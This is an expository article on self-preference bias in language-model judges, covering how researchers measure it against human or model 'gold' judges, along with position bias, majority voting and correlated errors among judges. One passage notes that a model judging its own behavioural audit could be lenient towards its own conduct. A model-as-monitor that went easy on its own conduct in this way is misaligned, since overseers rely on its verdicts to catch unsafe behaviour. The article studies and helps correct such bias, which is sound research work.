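# Self-preference bias in language-model judges: measuring it against gold judges

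## Language-model judges and self-preference

Self-preference bias is the tendency of a large language model, when used to evaluate answers, to favour its own answers more than their quality warrants. A large language model is a program that generates text, and it can also judge which of two texts is better. Developers rely on these judgements because human evaluation is slow and expensive. Counting how often a model chooses its own answers cannot show whether it is biased, because a good model's answers are often better.

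### Comparing two answers and grading one

A language-model judge is a model that receives a question, one or more answers and instructions for assessing them, and returns a verdict. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and described their study of it as the first systematic one. In their standard prompt, they instruct the model to act as an impartial judge, to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail, and not to let the order or length of the answers affect its verdict. The model then writes a short explanation and ends with A for the first answer, B for the second or C for a tie.

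In pairwise comparison, the judge compares two answers to the same question. In single-answer grading, it sees only one answer and scores it, here from 1 to 10. Either format can include a reference solution, which helps where the judge is weak. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, judge answers to ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one.

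In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, from 15 pairs for six models to 190 for twenty. Single-answer grading avoids that growth, but it can miss small differences between two answers, and the grades are likely to shift when the judge changes. Reward models, which developers train to score answers, also take one answer at a time. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, counts the higher-scoring answer as the reward model's choice.

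Scoring and ranking can give opposite results on self-preference. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians, then had each model score and rank all eight answers with the models' names hidden. On a scale of 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but in the same session it ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers. Terra is a strict marker. Its strictness affects both answers in a comparison equally and so cancels out, which is a good reason to study self-preference in pairs.

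### Where judges are used

The most visible use of language-model judges is in benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which developers compare models. One example is Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes its method: a GPT-4 judge compares each model's answer with a baseline answer written by a different version of GPT-4. Any bias the judge has toward the style of this related model would lower every other model's score. Language-model judges are also used in medical benchmarks, and Ansari and colleagues cite a review of these in which OpenAI's models were the most common judges.

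In preference training, a developer collects pairs of answers, marks the better one in each, and trains a model to produce answers like the better ones. If a language model does the marking, its biases enter the trained model. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, list reward modelling among the uses of judges, along with self-refinement, where a model criticises and rewrites its own drafts. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, add model routing, where software decides which of several models should handle a request.

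Developers also use judges to oversee other models. Before a release, Anthropic runs an automated behavioural audit in which one model probes the new model in simulated situations and a judge scores the transcripts. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a page of notes on the document that accompanied Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, the company had earlier given this work to a variant of the previous model so that no model would grade itself. For Mythos Preview, it used both the older Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself. The scores followed the same trends with either model, so Anthropic found no sign of self-favouring. The document also has a separate section on self-preference. An error here is more serious than a wrong rank on a leaderboard, because a judge that is lenient towards its own conduct could pass behaviour that another model would flag.

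### Why the self-choice rate cannot measure bias

Researchers use "self-preference" to mean that a judge chooses its own answer. Self-preference bias is the part of that preference that answer quality does not explain. Much of the early confusion in the field comes from treating all self-preference as bias.

Suppose a model and a weaker comparison model answer the same 100 questions, and careful readers who do not know which model wrote which answer prefer the first model's answer on 90 of them. If the first model then judges the same answers without bias, it should choose its own about 90 times. Measuring that result against an even split would wrongly show a 40-point bias, even though the 90% correctly reflects how often the first model's answer was better.

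If a strong opponent replaces the weak one, readers might prefer the judge's answer on only 30 questions while the judge chooses itself on 45. The self-choice rate is then half what it was against the weak opponent, but the judge now gives itself 15 more wins than readers do. The self-choice rate depends on the opponent as well as the judge, so it can fall while the bias rises.

Quality and bias are confounded in the same way in real judges' rankings. The next table uses the medical rankings of Ansari and colleagues. The middle column gives the share of competing answers that each judge ranked below its own. The last column gives the average share that the other seven judges ranked below that judge's answers, calculated from the published ranks and win rates.

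| Model | Rivals ranked below its own answer, by its own judgement | By the other seven judges |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | about 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | about 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | about 48% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | about 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | about 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | about 47% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | about 20% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | about 14% |

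Claude Opus 5 mostly deserves its figure in the middle column, which looks the most suspicious, because the other judges also put its answers first. GPT-5.6 Sol chooses its own answers less often than Opus 5 does, but its judgments of them differ much more from the other judges'. Qwen 3.8 27B also places its own answers somewhat higher than the other judges do, although its win rate alone would suggest no bias, or even a bias against itself, because it loses most of its own comparisons. The physicians' review of these answers is incomplete, so the last column of the table shows only other models' judgments, not yet those of doctors.

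Across models, the self-choice rate largely follows ability. Chen, Wei and colleagues had eleven judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. Judges that were more accurate at the tasks themselves chose their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.80, 0.82 and 0.77. Using self-choice rate to rank these judges by bias would therefore largely rank them by skill.

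Self-preference also appears when judges grade one answer at a time. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten models to select story elements from a common list and then grade their own and one another's selections from 1 to 7. Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections an average of 4.88 and the other models' selections 3.79, the widest margin of the ten. Nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best.

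Comparing a judge's verdicts with its opponent's can give a misleading measure of self-preference, because the opponent is also judging its own answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) report an example in *Beyond the Surface*. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct chose its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 52.3% of items, while Llama, judging the same pairs, chose Qwen's on 50.0%. This comparison suggests that Qwen slightly favors its own answers. But three models that had written neither answer gave Qwen 54.5%, more than it gave itself. On the 500 items in the sample, that difference amounts to eleven verdicts, which is too few to show that Qwen underrates its own answers, but the result doesn't support a claim of self-preference.

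### The comparison with human votes in 2023

Zheng and colleagues had already used human judgements to check for this bias, which they called "self-enhancement bias", a term from research on social cognition. They asked whether a model wins more often when it is the judge than when human readers are.

Zheng and colleagues used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. It has ten questions in each of eight categories, such as writing, coding and mathematics. Six models answered them: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude-v1, and the smaller Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes, while the language-model judges compared all the pairs. Zheng and colleagues then computed each model's average win rate, the mean of its win rates against the other five with ties excluded, once from the human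 votes and once from each judge's verdicts.

GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. The paper does not say whether these figures are percentage points. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Later authors often cite the numbers as the discovery of self-preference, but the paper notes that the judges also favoured some models other than themselves. It concludes that, with limited data and small differences, the study "cannot determine whether the models exhibit a self-enhancement bias."

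The caution was justified, because a judge that overrates several models, including itself, may have a general preference, perhaps for long answers, that its own answers happen to satisfy. The win rates also exclude ties. Zheng and colleagues showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as a tie. In a separate test with deliberately similar answers, Claude-v1 gave the same verdict in both orders only 23.8% of the time, against 65.0% for GPT-4. Claude-v1's figure, the largest of the three, may therefore rest on a small share of its verdicts. A controlled experiment would have helped, but Zheng and colleagues point out that it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

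With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters on 85% of the MT-Bench comparisons, and the humans agreed with one another on 81%. A judge that agrees with people this often can still favor its own answers in the remaining cases.

A public ranking from the same month also suggests self-preference, but the evidence has the same weakness. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) listed MT-Bench scores assigned by GPT-4 beside ratings from Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two anonymous models. GPT-4 came first on both lists. GPT-4 scored GPT-3.5-turbo, also from OpenAI, slightly above Claude-v1 (7.94 to 7.90), whereas the visitors' votes put Claude-v1 well ahead (1178 to 1130). GPT-4 may have favoured a model from its own developer, but the visitors asked their own questions rather than those of MT-Bench, and the 0.04-point gap in MT-Bench scores is very small.

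The 2023 study is better remembered for its method than for its finding. Barzdukas and colleagues credit it with using human labels to separate illegitimate bias from justified choices. The study provided the comparison needed for that separation but did not claim to have made it.

### Three sources for an outside standard

The human votes served as an outside standard because the voters judged the same answers and had no stake in who wrote them. A self-choice rate of 90% could be too high, too low or about right, and determining which requires such a standard.

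People are the most direct source of gold judgments, since the judge is usually meant to predict human preference. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared judges with human evaluators and found significant self-preference in GPT-4. *Play Favorites* (2025) tested nine judges using expert annotations on more than 5,000 prompt-response pairs, and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet systematically scored their own responses higher after controlling for quality. Human judgments are expensive, however, and people disagree. Two people differed on one comparison in five on MT-Bench, so a single vote can't establish which response is better.

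Tasks with checkable answers let researchers test a judge without relying on anyone's opinion. Chen, Wei and colleagues used mathematics problems with known results, multiple-choice questions with an answer key, and programming tasks that can be checked by running the code. To score a judge's accuracy, they kept only the items on which exactly one of the two answers was correct, so that the right verdict was indisputable. But people mostly use language-model judges to evaluate summaries, advice and conversation, which have no answer key, and a judge's behavior on mathematics problems may be a poor guide to its behavior on those tasks.

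Other models can judge open-ended answers at little cost, which makes them the practical choice for large experiments. Chen, Wang and colleagues combined the verdicts of three models that had written neither answer and called the result a gold judgment. They checked it against human annotators on 100 pairs. The overall win rates were close, 66% from the models and 63% from the annotators, but the two groups agreed on only 74 of the 100 pairs. That compares reasonably well with the 81% agreement among the MT-Bench voters, though the two studies used different questions and models. Models that learned from similar text may also share preferences that people do not.

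To measure self-preference with this third source, researchers ask a judge to choose between its own answer and a comparison model's on many items. They also take the majority verdict of uninvolved models, the gold judges, on the same pairs. They then subtract the share of items on which the gold judges prefer the judge's answer from the share on which the judge itself prefers it. A positive difference means the judge chose its own answers more often than the gold judges did, whether or not it recognised them as its own.

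## Turning the judge's choice into a probability

A judge that replies with a single label gives the same reply whether it prefers its own answer strongly or only slightly. Researchers can measure the strength of that preference from the model's output probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the whole reply is "1" or "2", the probabilities of those two tokens show how strongly the judge preferred one answer over the other.

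### From two answers to one number

Barzdukas and colleagues took 1,000 news articles from the XSUM dataset. Two models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5, summarised each article in one sentence of at most 30 words. Llama then acted as the judge. For each article, it received the text, both summaries, labelled "Summary1" and "Summary2", and an instruction to reply with only "1" or "2" to show which it preferred.

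The probabilities of the two labels rarely add up to one, because the model also assigns a little probability to other tokens. Suppose the judge gives 0.54 to "1" and 0.36 to "2". Dividing each by their sum, 0.90, gives 0.60 and 0.40. If the first summary is the judge's own, its self-choice probability on this item is 0.60. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) normalised the label probabilities this way in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, an early study of whether models favour text they recognise as their own.

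Models without instruction training do not reliably reply with a bare label, so Chen, Wang and colleagues gave these judges two worked examples before each question. The examples can change the result slightly. When they also gave examples to instruction-trained models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's win rate for its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 82.0% to 78.0%. In the other five pairings, the win rate changed by at most two percentage points.

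Allowing only two labels also hides ties. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge* that forced choices cannot reveal how often a judge rates two answers equal. A split of 60 to 40 could come from a judge that always has a preference, or from one that rates the answers equal half the time, prefers the first 30% of the time and prefers the second 20% of the time. A self-choice probability near one half can mean that the judge rates the answers equal or that it prefers each about equally often.

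Researchers can also derive such a score from separate ratings. Panickssery and colleagues asked the judge to rate each summary on its own from 1 to 5 and averaged the five possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. They then divided the rating of the judge's own summary by the sum of that rating and the other summary's. Ratings of 5 and 4 give a score of 0.56, and ratings of 5 and 1 give only 0.83. These scores therefore cover a narrower range than the pairwise probabilities, which makes the two hard to compare directly.

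### The selection gap

Barzdukas and colleagues summarise a judge's choices with a probability-weighted difference, which they call self-preference bias. For n items, it is:

selection gap = (1/n) × Σ [P(own) − P(other)]

P(own) is the self-choice probability and P(other) is the probability of choosing the comparison model's answer. Since the two add up to one after normalising, P(other) equals 1 − P(own), and each term in the sum equals 2 × P(own) − 1. Averaging over the items gives:

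selection gap = 2 × (mean self-choice probability) − 1

A judge with a mean self-choice probability of 0.70 has a selection gap of 0.40. The gap rescales the mean so that an even split is 0 and probabilities of 0 and 1 become −1 and 1.

Neither version accounts for the quality of the answers, so the selection gap has the same weakness as a plain self-choice rate. A selection gap of 0.40 shows no bias if the gold judges prefer the judge's own answer on 70% of items (a gold win rate of 70%). If the gold win rate is 50%, the same gap means that the judge favors its own answers by 20 percentage points more than the gold judges do. Despite its name in the paper, the selection gap measures bias only when combined with the gold win rate.

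Barzdukas and colleagues do calculate the gold win rate and compare the judge's probabilities with it. The mean self-choice probability is the right number to compare, because the selection gap is on a different scale. For example, a judge with a mean self-choice probability of 0.70 has a selection gap of 0.40. Comparing that gap with a gold win rate of 0.50 would make the judge appear to underrate itself, even though its mean is well above the gold win rate. Several of the same researchers later avoided this problem in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026), which defines bias as the mean self-choice probability minus the gold win rate.

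### Mean probability and win rate

Another way to summarise the choices is to count each item as a win for the answer with the higher probability, which gives a win rate thresholded at one half. This win rate can differ greatly from the mean self-choice probability. A judge with a self-choice probability of 0.55 on every item has a mean of 55% and a win rate of 100%. If its probability drops to 0.45 on every item, the mean falls by ten points and the win rate falls to zero.

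Chen, Wang and colleagues define self-preference from the mean probability in their theory, but use the win rate in their experiments. Their theory follows the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, in which the probability of choosing an answer depends on the difference between the two answers' scores. They treat each score as the answer's true quality plus any bias the judge has towards it.

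They defend the substitution by comparing the count to a random draw with the judge's probability of success, and note that the error is small when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. The comparison does not hold for close items. At a probability of 0.55, random draws would pick the judge's own answer 55% of the time, but the threshold picks it every time.

The win rate matches how people use judges, since a benchmark normally records only the label and not how close the judge came to choosing the other answer. The mean self-choice probability can also mislead when researchers compare it with gold votes, which are all-or-nothing. Suppose a judge agrees with the gold vote on every item but always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.80. If the gold win rate is 90%, the judge's mean is 74%, and it appears to underrate itself by 16 points. If the gold win rate is 10%, the mean is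 26%, and the judge appears to overrate itself by 16 points. Less certain probabilities pull the mean towards one half, which can make a weak model look biased in its own favour and a strong one look biased against itself. Reporting both the mean and the win rate lets readers see when this is happening.

### When the order changes the verdict

Position bias can be larger than any self-preference. Panickssery and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and found that GPT-4 reversed its preference 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%, averaged over their tasks and datasets. These are old models, but reversals like these are why researchers now routinely ask every question twice, with the judge's own answer first and then second. Researchers differ in how they treat a pair when the two verdicts disagree.

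The table gives four invented items. On items 2 and 3, the judge chooses whichever answer comes first.

| Item | Self-choice probability, own answer first | Own answer second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

With the same judge and the same answers, the self-choice rate depends on how the choices are scored. Averaging the orders and then taking the mean across items gives 52.5%. Averaging the orders and then counting wins gives 75%, because items 2 and 3 both become narrow wins. Discarding those two items leaves one win out of two, or 50%. Counting them as ties gives one win out of four, or 25%.

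Averaging keeps every item, and Panickssery and colleagues, Chen, Wang and colleagues, and Roytburg and colleagues all use it. However, it hides why a score is close to one half. A judge that follows position and gives its own answer 0.90 in first place and 0.10 in second gets an average of 0.50. A judge that has no preference and gives it 0.50 in both places gets the same average. Position bias also produces many averages close to one half, where the choice between mean probability and win rate matters most.

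Barzdukas and colleagues instead discard the items on which answer order changes the verdict, for both the judge and the gold judges. The remaining verdicts are stable, but the discarded items are likely to include many close calls, where a judge's slight preference for its own answer could decide the outcome. The sample also shrinks by different amounts for different judges. At the 2024 reversal rates, about 750 of 1,000 items would remain for GPT-4, 420 for GPT-3.5 and 110 for Llama 2, so a comparison of their self-choice rates would rest on largely different questions. The gold win rate also needs recalculating on the remaining items. Panickssery and colleagues tried discarding instead of averaging and still found self-preference, although the results now differed between their two datasets.

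Chen, Wei and colleagues turn disagreements into ties. Their judges can choose either answer or declare a tie, and the researchers combine the verdicts from the two orders by a fixed rule:

- If the verdicts agree, that verdict stands.
- If one is a tie and the other names a winner, the winner stands.
- If they name different winners, the result is a tie.

The final ties therefore include both pairs that the judge rated equal and pairs where it chose by position. The rule also gives a full win to an answer that the judge preferred in one order and rated equal in the other. Chen, Wei and colleagues divide the number of times the judge chose its own answer by the number of all comparisons, including ties, so a judge with strong position bias gets a lower self-preference ratio even if it never favours the comparison model.

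A more exact correction uses log-odds, the logarithm of P(own) divided by P(other). Zhang and colleagues assume that position adds a fixed amount to a judge's log-odds in one order and subtracts the same amount in the other. The average of the two log-odds is then the judge's preference between the answers, and half their difference is the effect of position. Separating the two effects requires results from both orders. For item 2 in the table, the log-odds are 2.20 and −1.39. The preference is therefore 0.41, equivalent to a self-choice probability of 0.60, and the position effect is 1.79, more than four times as large.

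The plain average for item 2 was 0.55, which is closer to one half than 0.60 is. Under Zhang and colleagues' assumption, averaging probabilities always pulls them towards one half but never past it. A win rate from averaged probabilities would then still count the right winner, but their mean would understate the preference. Real judges' position effects may not be fixed, since they could depend on the length or difficulty of the answers. Even after the correction, the preference reflects both the quality of the answers and any bias towards the judge's own.

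With more than two answers, swapping the order once is not enough to correct for position effects. Ansari and colleagues had judges rank eight answers at a time. They estimated how much each position shifted a judge's ranks, compared with the ranks that judge usually gave the same model, and subtracted that shift from every rank before calculating self-preference. This removes a judge's average position bias but would leave any position effect that varies from question to question.

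### Prompts that hide or state authorship

The prompts described so far do not identify who wrote which answer. Barzdukas and colleagues call this the unaware setting. In their prompt, the user has found two summaries and wants to choose one for their records. Chen, Wang and colleagues similarly describe the answers as "two independent responses". A judge may still favour its own writing, since hiding the author's name leaves the text unchanged.

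In the aware setting, the judge is also told who wrote each summary. The sample items from Barzdukas and colleagues label one summary "your response" and the other "other model's response", and the judge still answers "1" or "2". The question is otherwise the same as in the unaware setting, so a change in the verdict suggests that the labels caused it.

The paper also includes a second aware prompt that changes much more. It tells the judge that it wrote one of the summaries, asks it to consider its own writing preferences, and has it reply "Mine" or "Other", with an optional explanation afterwards. A higher self-choice probability with this prompt might come from the request to consider its preferences as much as from the information about authorship.

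When the labels are "1" and "2", swapping the order gives the judge's own answer each label once, so a bias toward the token "1" largely cancels out. With "Mine" and "Other", however, the judge's own answer is labeled "Mine" in both orders. If the model is more likely to produce "Mine" than "Other" regardless of which answer it prefers, swapping cannot remove this bias, and the measured self-preference includes it.

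Swapping the source labels is a stronger check. Panickssery and colleagues ran their comparison once with correct labels and once with each summary labeled as the other author's. If the judge's preference switches with the labels, it is responding to the stated authorship. If the judge still prefers the summary it wrote, the cause is something in the writing or its quality.

### Judges without token probabilities

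Some companies do not give access to label probabilities. Chen, Wang and colleagues had this problem with three proprietary models (Claude-3.5-Haiku, Qwen-Plus and GLM-4-Plus). They compared each model's answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 500 instructions sampled from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. Because they could see only the printed label, they asked for a verdict with the answers in each order and counted any disagreement as a tie. All three models changed their verdicts on more than 45% of items.

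Claude-3.5-Haiku chose its own answer in both orders on 51.8% of items and Llama's on 1.8%. The other 46.4% were ties. Without the ties, it chose its own answer in 96.6% of cases, against a gold figure of 88.0%. The 8.6-point difference looks like self-preference, but it depends heavily on the excluded items. In a sample of 500, Claude's rate would be based on about 268 verdicts, with about 232 excluded.

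Counting each tie as half a win, as averaging the two printed labels would, lowers Claude's self-choice rate to 75.0%, 13 points below the gold figure. If Claude gave its own answer slightly more probability than the other on every tied item, a win rate based on probabilities would be 98.2%, and if it gave its own answer slightly less on all of them, the rate would be 51.8%. The gold figure lies inside that range, so we cannot tell from the labels alone whether Claude overrates or underrates its answers across the full sample.

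Restricting both figures to the untied items would make the comparison fairer, but it could also shrink the difference. Claude probably kept its verdict after the swap most often where its answer was clearly better, and the gold judges may have preferred Claude's answers on more than 88.0% of those items. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude only that Claude may be biased, and say that a more accurate result requires its output probabilities. Researchers without access to them could estimate them by asking each question many times with random sampling and counting the labels, though this would cost correspondingly more.

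## Building gold labels by majority vote

The 88.0% figure that made Claude-3.5-Haiku seem to favour itself came from a vote among three other models. The reliability of such a vote depends on which models take part and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

### From single verdicts to a gold win rate

Researchers usually build the labels in five steps:

1. They choose an odd number of gold judges, normally three, that wrote neither answer and are not closely related to either writer.
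2. They show each gold judge every pair of answers in both orders and ask which answer is better.
3. They take the majority verdict on each pair as its gold vote.
4. They drop the pairs that have no majority.
5. They divide the number of gold votes for the judge's own answers by the number of pairs left. The result is the gold win rate.

If 900 of 1,000 pairs have a gold vote and 360 of those votes go to the judge's own answers, the gold win rate is 40%.

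Three gold judges that must each pick one answer cannot tie if they see the pair only once. Ties become possible when they see it in both orders, because a judge that picks whichever answer comes first votes once for each. Chen, Wang and colleagues average each judge's scores across the two orders. Some of their gold judges do not provide token probabilities, so the researchers count each printed label as 1 for the chosen answer and 0 for the other. A judge that reverses its verdict when the order changes then contributes one half to each answer.

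Suppose one gold judge prefers answer A in both orders and the other two change their verdicts when the order changes. The average for A is 0.67, so A wins because of one consistent judge. Roytburg and colleagues, who later reused the same data, require at least two of the three gold judges to agree. Read strictly, that rule gives this pair no gold vote. Barzdukas and colleagues would also drop the pair, because they discard items on which the order changes the verdict. The stricter rules probably give more reliable labels, but for an easier set of pairs.

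### Who votes

| Study | Gold judges | Judges under test | Shared developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash, DeepSeek-V3 | Mainly Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models | Google (Gemini and Gemma) |
| Barzdukas and colleagues | Phi-4, DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None |
| Roytburg and colleagues, news summaries | GPT-5 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 | OpenAI |

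Chen, Wang and colleagues chose gold judges for their judging ability, and tested models from other families so that the judges would not favour related models. The separation is incomplete, because Google makes both Gemini, a gold judge, and Gemma, a tested model. In a further test of reasoning models, DeepSeek-V3 also voted on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, another DeepSeek model. The researchers left stronger models such as GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro off the panel because of cost, and acknowledge that these might have given more reliable labels.

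In one experiment, Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in a new style. They then removed DeepSeek-V3 from the panel of gold judges because it had helped write the answers being compared. This left two gold judges, whose votes could only agree or tie.

The panel used by Barzdukas and colleagues has the cleanest separation between the developers of the gold judges and those of the models being compared. Microsoft, DeepSeek and Anthropic made the gold judges, Meta made the judge being tested, and OpenAI made the comparison model.

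For news summaries, Roytburg and colleagues replaced the panel with GPT-5 alone. They tuned its prompt against a small set of human judgments before using it on a larger set. A strong single judge can be as accurate as a panel of weaker ones, but OpenAI developed both GPT-5 and the two judges under test. If OpenAI's models prefer similar summaries, the gold win rate would hide part of the bias, because there was no other gold judge to outvote GPT-5.

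### What a vote adds

Suppose three gold judges each pick the better answer 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right on 51.2% of pairs (0.8³), and exactly two are right on another 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). The majority is right on 89.6% of pairs, almost ten points better than any single judge. With five such judges, the majority would be right on 94.2%.

The gain from voting depends on each judge being right more than half the time. If three independent judges are each right on only 40% of some difficult type of pair, their majority vote is right on 35.2%, so voting makes the labels on those pairs worse than a single judge's.

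Errors are also unlikely to be independent, because some pairs are hard for every judge. Suppose each judge is right 95% of the time on three quarters of the pairs and 35% of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy is still 80%. If errors are independent within each group, the majority is right on 99.3% of the easy pairs but only 28.2% of the hard ones, or 81.5% overall. The vote now adds 1.5 points instead of 9.6.

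When Chen, Wang and colleagues extend their model of quality plus bias to the gold judges, they similarly assume that averaging removes the biases if they are small or vary around zero. For example, three gold judges might compare two equally good answers with biases towards the first of 0.4, −0.3 and −0.1 on the log-odds scale. Their probabilities of choosing it are 0.60, 0.43 and 0.48, and the average is 0.50, which is correct for equally good answers. If all three have a bias of 0.4, the average is 0.60, and adding more judges with the same bias doesn't change it.

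### Requiring a unanimous verdict

Researchers can also accept a label only when every gold judge agrees. With three independent judges at 80% accuracy, a unanimous verdict is right 98.5% of the time, but all three agree on only 52% of pairs. On the other 48%, a two-to-one majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge. Requiring unanimity therefore makes the labels much more reliable but discards almost half the data, including most of the close calls.

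Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, apply a unanimity rule to a different task, in which models answer a question about a passage and seven judges mark each answer correct or incorrect against a reference answer. A judgment counts as self-preference when a model marks its own answer correct and all six other judges mark it incorrect. The paper also reports looser versions that require only five or four of the six to disagree with the model.

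| Other judges that reject the answer | Qwen 2 7B | Qwen 2 72B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.63% | 0.14% | 5.77% | 0.26% |
| At least five | 2.06% | 0.34% | 12.04% | 0.77% |
| At least four | 4.48% | 0.85% | 14.77% | 1.62% |

Ho and colleagues conclude that there is no self-preference bias in this task, apart from a small effect in Llama 3.1 8B. They suggest that a reference answer leaves little room for it. That is plausible, but their rule also makes self-preference hard to detect, because one lenient judge is enough to keep a case from being counted. Six independent judges that each recognise a wrong answer 80% of the time would all reject it only 26% of the time. The panel also includes Mistral 7B, whose verdicts had an average correlation of only 0.65 with human ones, compared with 0.85 for Qwen 2.5 72B. When Llama 3.1 8B judges itself, two of the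 other six judges are larger Llama models, and either could accept a wrong answer because it makes the same mistake.

The percentages are also low because Ho and colleagues divide by all answers that differ in wording from the reference, and many of those are correct. On HotpotQA, one of their four datasets, Qwen 2.5 72B accepted about 86% of Qwen 2 72B's answers that did not match the reference exactly. For that model, the rate among wrong answers must be several times higher than the figure in the table.

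A unanimity rule suits a search for clear examples of self-preference because it produces few false positives. Studies of pairwise judging use a majority rule because they also need labels on close pairs to calculate a gold win rate.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Language models often make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer. The answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third of the time expected if models chose at random among the three wrong options.

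On a second leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% against 13% expected by chance. Part of the excess may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Whatever the cause, if three gold judges all choose the same wrong option, the majority vote will produce a wrong label.

Choosing gold judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. In a regression on the Helm data, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised the rate at which two models' errors matched by only 2.2 percentage points. Accuracy had a much larger effect. For two models from different developers, the predicted rate rises from 60% if both have average accuracy to about 74% if both are one standard deviation above average. On the Hugging Face data, the effects were closer in size: 6.6 points for a shared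 developer, 7.6 for a shared base architecture and about 5 for the same increase in accuracy.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether such overlap affects judging. They needed a measure of similarity that does not simply reward accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions by chance. Their measure corrects for this:

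similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than expected, and higher scores mean their mistakes are more similar. The measure uses the models' answer probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions twice, once with answer options and once without. They calculated similarity from the multiple-choice answers. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing a key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. More accurate models deserve higher marks and may also resemble a good judge, so the researchers controlled for accuracy. The correlation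 fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for all nine judges.

In one example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The judge thus rated the less accurate model higher, apparently because that model was more similar to it.

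These results weaken the assumption that a model is neutral just because it wrote neither answer. But they are correlations, as Goel and colleagues acknowledge, and they concern questions with right answers, so they don't show how often gold judges share a mistaken preference between two summaries.

The problem may also grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. They found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and warn that this could undermine panels of judges. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with a stronger model would probably still improve the labels, because a stronger judge makes fewer mistakes, but the vote would correct fewer of those that remain.

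Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models, and found that this method overrated less accurate models and underrated more accurate ones. The judge accepts wrong answers that match its own mistakes and rejects right answers to questions it got wrong. A panel of 2024 models could therefore underrate a much stronger model's answers, which would make that model appear to favour itself.

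### Relatives through training data

Models can also come to share preferences through training. Developers often train a new model on answers written by an existing one, and the new model picks up some of its style. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied what happens when the model that wrote the training answers, or a relative of it, then judges the new model. They distinguish three kinds of relation:

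- The judge and the writer of the training data are the same model.
- One of them descends from the other, through further training or through training on its outputs.
- They belong to the same family, such as different versions of GPT.

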